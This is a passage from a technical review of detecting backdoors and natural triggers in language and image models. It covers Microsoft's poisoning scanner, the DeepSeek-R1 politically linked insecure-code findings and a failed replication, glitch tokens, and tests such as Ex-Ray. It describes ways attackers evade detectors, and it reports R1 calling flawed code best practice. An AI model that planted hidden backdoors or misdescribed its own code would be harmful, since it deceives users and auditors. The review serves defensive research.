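3. Put short pieces of these sequences in front of test prompts and score them. A piece scores well if the rest of the prompt pays little attention to it, if the model becomes more certain of its next tokens, and if the output differs from the usual one.
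4. Take the ten best candidates and flag the model if any of them changes its answers by more than a set amount.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on two kinds of backdoor. It detected 36 of the 41 models whose trigger made them repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and five of the six whose trigger made them write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, though that is a small sample. One clean Llama-2 model came close to the threshold because an ordinary phrase about becoming a doctor made its answers to different questions unusually similar.

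The clean-model result applies only to the test for fixed outputs, which measures how much more alike the answers become. For insecure code, the scanner flags a model if a candidate trigger at least doubles the rate of vulnerable programs, and the paper gives no false-positive rate for that test. The missing rate matters for one of the five detections, where the recovered string worked but looked nothing like the planted trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard it as a "fuzzy" trigger, a variation that still activates the backdoor. But the string is a fragment of program code, and it might also lead an unpoisoned model to write less secure code. Testing it on the original model would show whether it does.

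They have better evidence of fuzziness from the fixed-output models. When they tested random subsets of the trigger's tokens, a single token activated the smallest model's backdoor about half of the time. In two larger models, the scanner recovered strings that had almost nothing in common with the planted trigger but worked on every test prompt, apparently because they began with the same punctuation mark. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger activated the backdoors in two language models, and that the position of these words in the prompt made little difference. Fuzziness makes a backdoored model easier to catch, because the defender doesn't need the exact trigger, but a defender who has found a working string may not know what the attacker planted.

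Unlike ordinary trigger inversion, however, the scanner can provide evidence about the training data as well as the model's behaviour, because a model may reproduce a whole training example, including the trigger, request and wrong answer. The example does not show who added it to the training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a well-meaning user might include poisoned data by accident.

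Microsoft says in its announcement that the scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and may miss other backdoors, such as fingerprints that developers plant to identify their own models. Hughes and colleagues add that it assumes the trigger is a single fixed phrase at the start of the prompt. The test models may also have been easy cases, since half of the training examples for the fixed-output backdoor were poisoned, giving the models many chances to memorise the trigger. The scanner still missed five of them. In three, it chose part of the hostile sentence instead of the trigger, and in the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring sequences.

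The results partly contradict the claim that a defender must know the attack objective. The scanner found many planted triggers without a description of what the triggers did. But its last step uses one score for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, and the researchers weighted the search differently for the two tasks. A defender may be able to collect candidate triggers without knowing the objective, but still needs some idea of the misbehaviour to tell which ones matter.

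### Backdoors planted differently

All these results depend on how the researchers planted their backdoors. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) finds that the success of trigger inversion varies greatly with how intensely a model trains on the poisoned data. Backdoors were significantly harder to detect when the training was either more aggressive or more conservative than usual. A good score on a benchmark that uses one typical recipe may therefore be poor evidence that a detector will work against an attacker who uses another.

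Attackers can also adapt to a particular detector. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that ranks every token in the vocabulary using only a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model. In the basic test, the top-ranked token was part of the planted trigger. Unlike a high ASR, this evidence comes from the changes that training made to the weights.

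Khilar then attacked the method in two ways. The first attack kept the backdoor out of the layers that the method examines and filled those layers with other changes, and the method recovered the trigger in none of the 16 models. The second attack penalised the method's statistic during poisoning. This also reduced recovery to zero, while the trigger still worked every time and accuracy on clean inputs did not change. In all eight models poisoned this way, the trigger still ranked first at some individual place in the weights, but an auditor who did not already know the trigger would have no obvious way to tell which place to trust.

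## Trigger-like behaviour observed in released language models

Released models come with no list of planted triggers, and outsiders can often download the weights but seldom the training data, so if a phrase makes a model misbehave, they have to infer why. The best-documented example is DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The US security firm CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that R1 writes less secure code for customers the Chinese government is likely to dislike.

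### CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes an experiment with 50 coding tasks in areas such as databases and cryptography. The researchers varied only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The prompt always called the model a helpful assistant that generates code, and usually added whom the code was for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The researchers tried 121 versions of the prompt and ran each task five times with each, which gave 250 answers per version and 30,250 per model. They ran the published weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the results.

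Serious security flaws appeared in 19% of R1's programs when the prompt named no customer, and in 27.2% when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. The increase is about 8 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

Planted triggers typically work almost every time, but this phrase works far less often. Without it, 81% of programs would have been secure, and it makes about one in ten of those insecure. The phrase resembles the weak natural triggers that Chen and colleagues found in code models.

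The difference is also less certain than it looks. If each percentage comes from 250 answers, the z-score is about 2.2. When 120 versions are compared with the baseline, about two would look this bad by chance alone. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked a particularly bad result, since it gives the rate for one very specific customer but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. CrowdStrike does say that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code. Pooling all the prompts that mention Tibet would give a much stronger test than a single version, but without the pooled rates readers cannot judge the size of the effect.

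An earlier Washington Post report on the same research gives further figures. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes the report at length.

| Customer in the prompt | Programs with flaws (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0 |
| Industrial control system | 22.8 |
| Industrial control system in Tibet | 27.2 |
| Industrial control system run by Islamic State | 42.1 |

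If these figures are comparable, mentioning an industrial control system without Tibet accounts for almost half of the increase from 19% to 27.2%. Adding Tibet to that prompt raises the rate by the remaining 4.4 points, which gives a z-score of only about 1.1 with 250 answers per prompt.

### The automated judge and the refusals

CrowdStrike used another language model as a judge to score each of the 30,250 programs from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human scored 85 randomly chosen answers in the same way, and the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Random mistakes by the judge would make a real difference between prompts look smaller, so they can't explain the result, but harsher scoring of programs that mention Tibet could. The human check can't rule this out, because it covered fewer than one answer per version of the prompt.

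R1 also refused 45% of the requests to write programs for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. In its reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering, R1 sometimes described Falun Gong as a sensitive group and then planned the program in detail, but its answer was a one-line apology. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch", because the behaviour must be in the weights if no outside filter was running.

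The refusals are a much bigger effect than the insecure code, and much easier to connect to Chinese politics. They are also less dangerous, since a user notices a refusal. But they complicate the comparison of code quality. R1 refused 61% of requests for Islamic State, so the 42.1% figure may be based on only about 100 programs. If R1 was more willing to attempt some tasks than others, those programs cover a different mix of tasks from the baseline.

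In one of CrowdStrike's two examples, R1 was asked for code to process PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet. It wrote secret values into the code, handled user data unsafely and produced invalid PHP, yet its response described the code as following PayPal's best practices. In the other example, R1 built a website for Uyghurs with a working sign-up form and an administration panel that anyone could open. When the request was repeated, every attempt had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords with weak or no protection. The same kind of site for a football fan club, which is a sensible control, had milder flaws, but CrowdStrike reports no rates for it.

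### A failed replication

A group on the forum LessWrong tried to reproduce the result and couldn't. As gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, explains, the group compared two of CrowdStrike's phrases with a control in four ways:

- They repeated CrowdStrike's method with 20 tasks and five answers to each, and a language model as judge.
- They asked the judge simpler questions, such as whether a program was open to one particular attack.
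- They tested whether the phrases made R1 worse at programming in general.
- They used 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a benchmark that checks code with fixed rules instead of a judge.

None of these tests showed a noticeable difference, but the first was too small to be informative. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, a test with 100 answers per group would give a significant result only about 28% of the time. The judge also rated 85% of the programs vulnerable even without a trigger phrase, so a phrase could not have raised that rate much. A reader who looked through the programs agreed with the judge, so the gap between 85% and CrowdStrike's 19% probably reflects different tasks or different definitions of "vulnerable".

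The CyberSecEval test is better evidence. With 282 answers per phrase, it would have had nearly a two-thirds chance of detecting the effect if CrowdStrike's rates were correct. In the programming tests, R1 also worked normally for a company that existed to promote Falun Gong, and began refusing only when the prompt tied the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group". This is hard to reconcile with a refusal rate of 45%, although the prompts differed. The group warns that CrowdStrike left out many experimental details and that it has no security background itself. The replication gives reason to doubt the size of CrowdStrike's effect, and perhaps whether it extends to other tasks, but it doesn't refute the original result.

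Public discussion has been less cautious. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, treated the finding as established, telling a US commission on China that the Chinese "are also surely aware" of it. Uren quotes a congressman who took it as proof that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal" against US security, but thinks this is not entirely justified. DeepSeek had not responded to the Washington Post's questions when Tom's Hardware covered the story in *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. CrowdStrike sells security products and benefits when companies worry about AI-written code.

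### Competing explanations

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause. It thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code for certain customers, perhaps on government orders, which would be the most alarming explanation. The effect is weak, which fits that view, because a saboteur would gain little from a trigger that spoils one program in ten. This isn't conclusive, since a saboteur might also want an effect weak enough to pass for an accident.

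CrowdStrike prefers an explanation based on political training. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training steps to comply. R1 could then have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and to behave badly when they appear. CrowdStrike compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated areas. The comparison is only an analogy, because insecure code was the narrow behaviour trained in the best-known experiment, whereas in R1 it would be the side effect.

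NIST (2025) found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as US models did. This finding makes a political slant in the models very plausible, but it doesn't show that the slant affects the code they write.

R1 could also have learned the negative associations from ordinary text, without any special political training. The Islamic State result, the largest effect reported, fits this explanation well because writers almost everywhere describe the group as violent. A model that associates Islamic State with harm might write harmful code for it regardless of its developers' views on Tibet.

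The Washington Post mentions uneven training data as another possible explanation. Code from Tibet might come from less experienced programmers, for example, and R1 might imitate it. Researchers could test this with a place that has few programmers but is not politically sensitive in China, such as Bhutan. If "based in Bhutan" worsened R1's code as much as "based in Tibet", politics would be a poor explanation.

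A more mundane explanation is that almost any change to a prompt affects the security of the code. *The Language of Security* (2026) finds that particular parts of a sentence, and their position in the prompt, significantly change how often open models write insecure code. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that tiny changes can introduce flaws, in tests that included the American model CodeLlama as well as Chinese models. These results suggest that an irrelevant phrase can make a difference even when the model is not biased, contrary to what CrowdStrike assumes. A better baseline would be the spread of flaw rates over many harmless phrases. CrowdStrike could probably calculate this from its existing data, since its list contains many such phrases, including mentions of a retail company and a healthcare provider.

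CrowdStrike found much the same biases, often stronger, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. This counts against pure chance, because an accident of R1's own weights would be less likely to carry over. But CrowdStrike tested both models with the same tasks, phrases and judge, so a flaw in the experiment would affect both.

### Later tests of Chinese coding models

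Other companies have since reported similar behaviour. Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026) compares four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It measures how much a vulnerability score changed when the prompt said the code was for the US government.

| Model | Change in vulnerability score (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5 |
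| Kimi K2.5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18 |

The figures range widely, and most of the concern comes from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. They may also be unstable, because the samples are small. Booz Allen's technical appendix reports 3,389 tests, but because of refusals only 1,016 could be scored for vulnerabilities, an average of seven or eight programs for each combination of the five models and 27 trigger phrases. The appendix gives no separate code-quality figures for Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, so it doesn't replicate CrowdStrike's main result.

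The two studies even disagree about American customers. Tom's Hardware reports that in CrowdStrike's tests, R1 wrote its most secure code for them. The studies tested different models, so both may be right, but then weaker code for China's opponents is not a consistent pattern. Booz Allen, a defence contractor that also evaluates AI models, recommends banning Chinese models from government use, but says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally.

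Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*, describes a cleaner test by the company Hirundo. Its researchers had a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder build the same web service 190 times for each named customer, changing only the customer in the request. They then ran real attacks on the apps, which avoids the problems of an automated judge. Apps for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those for a Chinese one, and apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28% more likely to leak users' secrets. Like CrowdStrike's "almost 50%", these are relative increases.

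Hirundo then altered the weights to remove the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and the gaps disappeared. Luria concludes that the vulnerability is in the weights and that the political alignment causes it. The first conclusion is unsurprising, since Hirundo ran the model itself. The second has more interesting support, because intervening on the suspected cause gives much better evidence than another comparison of prompts. But the experiment compared only the original model and the altered one. Any retraining might disturb a modest difference between customers, so a third copy, retrained on something unrelated to politics, would be a useful control. Hirundo also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells this kind of alteration.

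Even if Luria is right about the cause, "early evidence of backdoors" is misleading, because an effect of political training is a side effect unless somebody intended the training to weaken the code.

### Glitch tokens

Some released models respond strangely to particular strings because of how their vocabulary of tokens was chosen, not because of politics or attackers. Developers choose the tokens before training, often using a different collection of text from the training data. A string that is common in that collection can get its own token but hardly appear in the training data, so the model never learns what to do with it. Such a token is called a glitch token. The most famous is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that had its own token in GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that a version of GPT-3 answered "distribute" when asked to repeat it.

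Sander Land and Max Bartolo developed a systematic search for under-trained tokens in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024). Training adjusts a token's embedding only when the token appears, so a token that rarely or never appears keeps an embedding that is unusually small or resembles those of tokens known to be unused. They used the model's weights to find such tokens, then tested them by asking the model to repeat them. They typically confirmed 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary as under-trained, or 128 to 1,280 tokens in a vocabulary of 128,000. A later method, *GlitchMiner*, searches for tokens that leave the model most uncertain about what comes next.

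Glitch tokens are natural triggers only in a loose sense. They reliably disrupt the output, but the disruption can differ between requests, so there is often no single target. The TrojAI testers' term "natural vulnerability" fits them better.

Glitch tokens are also unusual because the weights contain good evidence of their origin. In the competition to find planted jailbreaks, the best teams looked for tokens whose embeddings had changed unusually much in one model, whereas training has barely changed a glitch token's embedding. An attacker could still choose a neglected token as a trigger, but poisoning would normally train its embedding or change how later layers respond to it. Checking the embedding therefore helps explain why an unknown token produces nonsense, but it doesn't help with "Tibet", a common word that the model has seen in many contexts.

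### What outsiders can learn without the training data

Prompt experiments can show that a phrase changes a model's output if everything else stays the same and the sample is large enough. Running the raw weights also rules out a filter in the company's online service as the cause. Finding out how the weights came to respond to the phrase requires other evidence.

DeepSeek has published the base model from which it trained R1, so researchers could give both models the same coding tasks. If the base model already wrote worse code when a task mentioned Tibet, the cause would probably lie in the text it learned from. If the effect appeared only in R1, the later training would be the more likely cause. Base models follow instructions less well, so researchers would need to adapt the prompts.

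Researchers can also intervene inside the model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a feature for alignment with the Chinese government in a DeepSeek-R1 model and a Qwen3 model. The study strengthens or weakens the feature and scores the models' answers to 30 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Tibet. Weakening this feature during CrowdStrike's coding tasks would test whether political alignment causes the insecure code, and would avoid the retraining that complicates Hirundo's result.

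Both experiments could narrow down the cause, but neither would show whether the effect was intended. If it appeared only in R1 and vanished when researchers weakened the political feature, DeepSeek might have made the model's code worse by accident while training it to avoid forbidden political opinions, or it might have done so deliberately. It would be more incriminating if the model reproduced training examples that paired Uyghur customers with flawed programs, like the memorised poison that Microsoft's scanner looks for. Even then, outsiders would need DeepSeek's records to learn whether its staff wrote those examples or unknowingly collected them from the internet.

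## Tests that try to separate planted from natural triggers

Researchers have built several tests to separate planted triggers from natural ones. With a model's weights and a few clean inputs, a tester can examine how a trigger takes effect inside the model, or alter the model or the input and see whether the trigger still works. Each test relies on an assumption about how the two kinds of trigger differ, and it can fail when an attack or an ordinary dataset doesn't fit that assumption.

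### How Ex-Ray compares features

Ex-Ray, Liu and colleagues' filter for ABS, treats a trigger as natural if it consists of features that separate the victim class from the target class, and as planted otherwise. Antlers, for example, are a natural trigger for "deer" because they help distinguish deer from other classes. A purple polygon that turns one traffic sign into another usually has nothing to do with either sign, so it would count as planted.

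Comparing pixels would not work, because the same object can appear in different places in two pictures. Ex-Ray instead compares feature maps in a later layer of the network. These are grids of numbers that each respond to a particular kind of pattern. Write a(x) for the feature maps of a picture x, and h for the rest of the network, which turns them into an answer. Ex-Ray looks for a mask M, with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature map, that meets two conditions for a picture v of the victim class V and a picture u of the target class T:

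h((1 − M)·a(v) + M·a(u)) = T

h((1 − M)·a(u) + M·a(v)) = V

Each picture keeps its own feature map where M is 0 and receives the other picture's where M is 1. Swapping the selected maps must be enough to move the victim picture into the target class and vice versa. Swapping every map always achieves this, so the search starts with a mask of ones and shrinks it. It uses many random pairs of pictures so that the mask describes the two classes rather than one particular pair.

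The full test has three steps:

1. Find the smallest mask M₁ that swaps the answers between clean victim pictures and clean target pictures.
2. Find the smallest mask M₂ that swaps the answers between clean victim pictures and the same pictures with the trigger.
3. Take the smaller of the two masks' values at each feature map and add these up. If the total exceeds a set share of the smaller mask's sum, call the trigger natural.

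Suppose a layer has five feature maps and mask M₁ is (0, 0, 1, 0.4, 1). If mask M₂ is (0, 0, 0.9, 0, 1), the overlap is 1.9 and the smaller mask also sums to 1.9, so the overlap is 100% and the trigger is natural. If M₂ is (1, 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0), the overlap is 0.2 out of 2.0, or 10%, which points to a planted trigger.

The masks can also differ by accident, because the search is partly random and uses few pictures. Ex-Ray therefore tries each mask in the other's place. It also counts the trigger as natural if both masks still swap the answers more than 80% of the time in each direction. Ex-Ray reports a model as clean if every trigger the scanner found is natural.

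### A poisoned model and a clean one

Model #7 from the second TrojAI round contains a planted purple polygon. ABS reconstructed a small patch that made the model classify the victim sign as the target sign. Ex-Ray classified the patch as planted because it worked largely through feature maps that the model doesn't use to tell the two signs apart.

Model #123 is the clean model with the two blue octagons. ABS found a patch there that resembled one sign's central symbol. The masks for that patch mostly overlapped, and Ex-Ray classified it as natural. Ex-Ray would presumably also classify the invented badge model as clean, since the red star is what distinguishes the tenth badge from the others.

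Simpler comparisons fail on these two models. Liu and colleagues measured how far a picture's feature maps were from those of the target class once a trigger was added. The distance was 0.74 for the natural trigger and 0.59 for the planted one, although a natural trigger might be expected to bring the feature maps closer. When they used only the 10% of neurons that a standard method ranked as most important, the distances were nearly the same, at 0.21 and 0.22. Such ranking methods find the neurons that a model uses to recognise a class, such as "blue octagon", whereas Ex-Ray has to find those that distinguish the class from one particular other class.

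The second swapping condition matters because a trigger can work by hiding features of the victim class instead of adding features of the target. In a clean model from Round 3, ABS found a patch resembling the target sign's symbol. The masks shared only one entry when they had to work in just one direction, but many when they had to meet both conditions.

### Results on the TrojAI models

Liu and colleagues ran ABS with generous size limits so that it would find most planted triggers, along with many false positives for Ex-Ray to remove. ABS runs one search for colour filters and another for patches, so the table lists the two kinds of planted trigger separately.

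| Models | Clean models flagged: ABS | With Ex-Ray | Poisoned models flagged: ABS | With Ex-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygons | 218 of 552 | 19 | 254 of 276 | 198 |
| Round 2, filters | 293 of 552 | 32 | 260 of 276 | 204 |
| Round 3, polygons | 208 of 504 | 46 | 235 of 252 | 200 |
| Round 3, filters | 334 of 504 | 39 | 213 of 252 | 149 |
| Round 4, polygons | 355 of 504 | 53 | 137 of 143 | 105 |
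| Round 4, filters | 376 of 504 | 46 | 331 of 361 | 242 |
| ImageNet, patches | 7 of 17 | 0 | 7 of 7 | 7 |

Ex-Ray removed between 78% and 100% of the false positives, but it also discarded 0 to 30% of ABS's correct detections. Liu and colleagues describe this share as an increase in missed backdoors, but the number of missed models can rise by far more than 30%. For polygon triggers in Round 2, it more than tripled, from 22 to 78.

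Ex-Ray may have judged the trigger correctly in some of these losses. A poisoned model can also have natural triggers, and ABS may have flagged some poisoned models because of those. Ex-Ray would be right to call such a trigger natural, but the model would still count as missed. The results are for whole models, so they don't show how often Ex-Ray judged triggers correctly.

Some of the false positives did not come from natural triggers. In Round 4, NIST supplied only 2 to 5 clean example pictures, compared with 10 to 20 in earlier rounds. A search can easily find a patch that works on so few pictures but not on others, and such a patch isn't a trigger in the usual sense. The small number of pictures probably explains why ABS flagged so many clean models in that round.

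Ex-Ray can also filter the results of other scanners. With Neural Cleanse, it cut false positives on the Round 2 models from 332 to 73, but correct detections also fell from 180 to 127. It made much less difference to a detector trained on 800 labelled TrojAI models, which flagged only 17 of 158 clean models on its own and nine with Ex-Ray. Given hundreds of similar labelled models, a detector can apparently learn most of the difference between clean and backdoored models without Ex-Ray.

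The method is also useful for large triggers, which a size limit alone cannot separate from natural ones. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, present it mainly for this purpose. In one experiment from the earlier version, a composite trigger combined features of cars and aeroplanes to make a model answer "bird". With a limit of 600 pixels, ABS flagged all five poisoned models and all 20 clean ones. Ex-Ray still flagged the five poisoned models but cleared 16 of the clean ones. One reconstructed trigger contained wheels, a feature unrelated to birds.

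### Where Ex-Ray goes wrong

Liu and colleagues examined one error of each kind. In a clean model, the victim and target signs looked alike, even in their central symbols, so almost any small disturbance could make the model classify one as the other. The patch that ABS found did not resemble the difference between the signs, so Ex-Ray misclassified a natural trigger as a planted one.

In one poisoned model, the main difference between the two signs was that one had a red border and the other a white one. The planted trigger was a red polygon, which shared so much with this difference that Ex-Ray classified it as natural and reported the model as clean. The TrojAI testers did not intend this, but an attacker could do it deliberately. For example, an attacker could plant antlers as a trigger by labelling antlered aeroplanes "deer". Ex-Ray should classify that trigger as natural, because antlers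 do separate deer from aeroplanes.

The verdict also depends on where the clean pictures come from, because Ex-Ray compares the trigger with those pictures, which may differ from the training data. For the classifier that confuses a soccer field with a schoolyard, the trigger counts as natural if the inspector's pictures of schools include soccer fields, since the field is then part of M₁. If the pictures come from a region where schools have no soccer fields, the field is probably missing from M₁, and Ex-Ray may falsely report an attack.

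### How defences react to natural triggers

Tao and colleagues applied defences against planted backdoors to clean models with natural triggers. If these defences work on planted triggers but fail on natural ones, their failure on a given trigger might be a sign that it is natural.

STRIP screens an input by blending it with many clean pictures and measuring the entropy of the model's predictions. The entropy is 0 bits if the model gives one class all the probability, and about 3.3 bits if it spreads the probability evenly over ten classes. A planted sticker should keep forcing the same answer after blending, so low entropy is suspicious. Tao and colleagues tested STRIP on 20 ImageNet models, setting it to reject 1% of clean pictures. It caught more than 80% of the pictures with universal natural patches on only three models. It worked on one model for label-specific patches and on none for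 style triggers.

They suggest that a natural trigger uses features the model also finds in ordinary pictures, so it loses its effect when pictures are blended. This is plausible, but they tested only natural triggers in this experiment and relied on earlier work for evidence that STRIP detects planted ones. A patch that works on 90% of ordinary pictures may also survive blending less well than one that works on nearly all of them, whether the patches are natural or planted.

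PatchCleanser, which blanks out parts of a picture and checks whether the model's answer changes, guaranteed correct answers for close to 0% of the pictures with natural triggers. This result does little to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones, because some of the triggers covered so much of the picture that blanking them out also hid the object, and a planted trigger of the same size would cause the same problem.

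Fine-pruning seems more promising as a test. It removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs, on the assumption that a backdoor uses them, then briefly retrains the model. Tao and colleagues found that it hardly removed natural triggers, and two other repair methods gave similar results. An inspector might conclude that a trigger that survives fine-pruning is natural.

But planted triggers often survive fine-pruning too. Lukas and Kerschbaum ran it with trusted images equal to 5% of the training data and allowed it to reduce accuracy by up to 2 percentage points. A simple planted patch still had an ASR of 60% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet, and two subtler triggers kept an ASR of 100% on CIFAR-10. So surviving fine-pruning is weak evidence that a trigger is natural.

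Retraining a model on its own triggers, with the correct labels, removes planted patches and also weakens natural ones. Tao and colleagues used it to cut the ASR of natural patches from 95% to 27%. Any evidence of a trigger's origin would therefore have to come from how easily retraining removes it. Liu and colleagues compared five clean and five poisoned CIFAR-10 models by giving each the same amount of retraining and then searching for triggers again. A larger trigger in the second search means the model is less vulnerable.

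| Models | Trigger size before | Trigger size after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 25.8 | 60.2 | 88.7 | 85.9 |
| Poisoned | 19 | 97 | 86.4 | 85.4 |

The poisoned models improved more and lost less accuracy. This would make sense if a model can do without a planted trigger but needs the features that a natural one uses. But ten models are too few to set a threshold, and a planted trigger that relied on a feature the model needs, such as antlers, should be as hard to remove as a natural one.

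Results on code models seem to contradict this. Chen and colleagues retrained defect detectors on correctly labeled examples containing natural triggers, and the average attack success rate fell from 37.7% to 1.9% on CodeBERT and from 68.1% to 1.2% on UniXcoder, with no loss of accuracy. However, they tested only the triggers used in retraining and didn't search for new ones. They acknowledge that triggers the first search missed could remain almost as effective as before.

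The other four defences gave inconsistent results. On CodeBERT's defect detector, one reduced the ASR from 37.7% to 15.4% and another raised it to 47.1%. When a defence can either raise or lower the ASR of natural triggers, its effect on a trigger of unknown origin is hard to interpret.

### Natural triggers inside code models

Chen and colleagues also looked for a difference between planted and natural triggers in the models' internal representations. Using 1,000 code samples, they measured how far planted triggers shifted the representations in each of the 12 layers of a poisoned copy of CodeBERT, and did the same for natural triggers in a clean copy.

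| Trigger | Layer 1 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 0.34 | 1.08 | 6.66 | 7.82 |
| Natural | 0.97 | 1.80 | 1.94 | 2.82 |

The planted triggers had little effect until layer 8, where the shift grew sixfold. In the later layers, samples with a planted trigger formed a distinct cluster, while those with a natural trigger stayed mixed with clean samples. Chen and colleagues conclude that natural triggers are more entangled with normal behaviour and therefore harder to detect.

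The comparison does not separate the effect of a trigger's origin from the effect of its strength. The planted triggers changed the model's answer almost every time, whereas CodeBERT's natural triggers for this task worked 18% of the time in one direction and 57% in the other. Code whose classification doesn't change is less likely to move to a different part of the model's internal space. A fairer comparison would use a weakly planted trigger that works about 40% of the time, or include only the samples whose answer changed.

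If clustering were used as a test, a separate cluster of examples would suggest a planted trigger. But an unusually strong natural trigger, such as a word that appears with only one label, might also produce a separate cluster. An attacker can avoid producing one by designing poisoned examples that blend in with clean ones.

### Comparing the model with a repaired copy

Lukas and Kerschbaum look for triggers that work on the suspect model but not on a repaired copy. They reason that someone who only poisons the data controls what the model learns but not which weights store it. There should therefore be a similar set of weights that keeps the model's accuracy but lacks the backdoor.

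The repair moves each class's internal representation away from its old position, and the trusted pictures help the model relearn the ordinary classes in their new positions. None of these pictures contains the planted trigger, so the trigger loses its connection to the target class.

A planted trigger might then work on 95% of pictures in the original and 5% in the copy, which would give an anomaly score of 0.90. A universal perturbation that worked on 95% and 85% would score only 0.10. (The algorithm printed in the paper subtracts the repaired model's accuracy instead of the trigger's success rate. That would give high scores to triggers that fool both models, so it is probably a slip.)

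For six planted attacks on CIFAR-10, the AUC was between 0.65 and 0.76, which is better than guessing but much too low to justify accusing anyone. On ImageNet, it was at least 0.95 for four of the attacks but only 0.63 and 0.55 for the other two. The ImageNet figures are rough because Lukas and Kerschbaum trained only three models per setting in their main experiments.

Triggers planted with few poisoned pictures were especially hard to detect. With five poisoned pictures in the CIFAR-10 training data, a patch had an attack success rate of 69%, but the detection AUC was 0.56. With 20 pictures, the attack success rate was 99% and the AUC was 0.80.

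The adversarial perturbation behind the score of 0.55 may also fool the repaired copy, even though the repair reduced its ASR from 46% to 7% or less. The search evidently failed to find a trigger that exploited this difference, so even a good repair does not guarantee detection.

The test assumes that repair removes planted triggers but not natural ones. The method is meant to disable behaviour that the trusted pictures don't exercise, and 1% of CIFAR-10 is only about 50 pictures per class. If a natural trigger depends on a feature of a few unusual training pictures, the repair may remove it too, which would make it look planted. If many of the trusted cats wear hats, the copy may continue to associate hats with cats, and a hat trigger planted by an attacker would then look natural.

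### Changing the prompt

In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a suspected trigger still works after small changes. They studied TrojAI models based on Llama 2, in which each planted phrase produces a fixed, unrelated response. For example, "It is produced in the liver" makes one model write about the American football player Robert Griffin III.

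Their method first compares the suspect model with a clean Llama 2 and keeps the 600 tokens whose probability as a first word has risen most. It then has the suspect model continue from these tokens and looks for at least five tokens in a row with a probability close to 1. Ordinary memorised text can also produce this pattern, so a verification step changes capital letters, inserts characters such as "!" or adds a phrase such as "Be concise".

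The model's score is the largest share of variations that lead to the same response. If 30 of 50 variations of a candidate produce the sentence about Griffin, the score is 0.6. On six poisoned and six clean test models, the score separated the two groups perfectly, and no clean model scored above 0.15. A broader search that followed 32 possible continuations at once had an AUC of 0.97, which means that in one of the 36 pairs of a clean and a poisoned model, the clean model scored higher. That clean model had a string that kept producing the same response across variations as consistently as a planted trigger does.

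Bhasin and colleagues also applied the changes to the five models from the competition to find planted jailbreaks. Here they measured how much each change altered the harmfulness score of the model's answers. The table gives the average percentage change for the planted trigger and for the strings that contestants found.

| Change and type of string | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
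|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase added, planted trigger | 7 | 5 | 27 | 73 | 24 |
| Phrase added, contestants' strings | 136 | 28 | 78 | 141 | 54 |
| Characters changed, planted trigger | 4 | 2 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Characters changed, contestants' strings | 44 | 6 | 29 | 56 | 42 |

The planted trigger was more stable than the contestants' strings in every model. Ranking all the strings by stability separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.90 when the test added phrases and 0.84 when it changed characters. But no single threshold works for all five models, because adding a phrase changed the planted trigger's effect by 73% in model 4 and the effect of the contestants' strings by only 28% in model 2.

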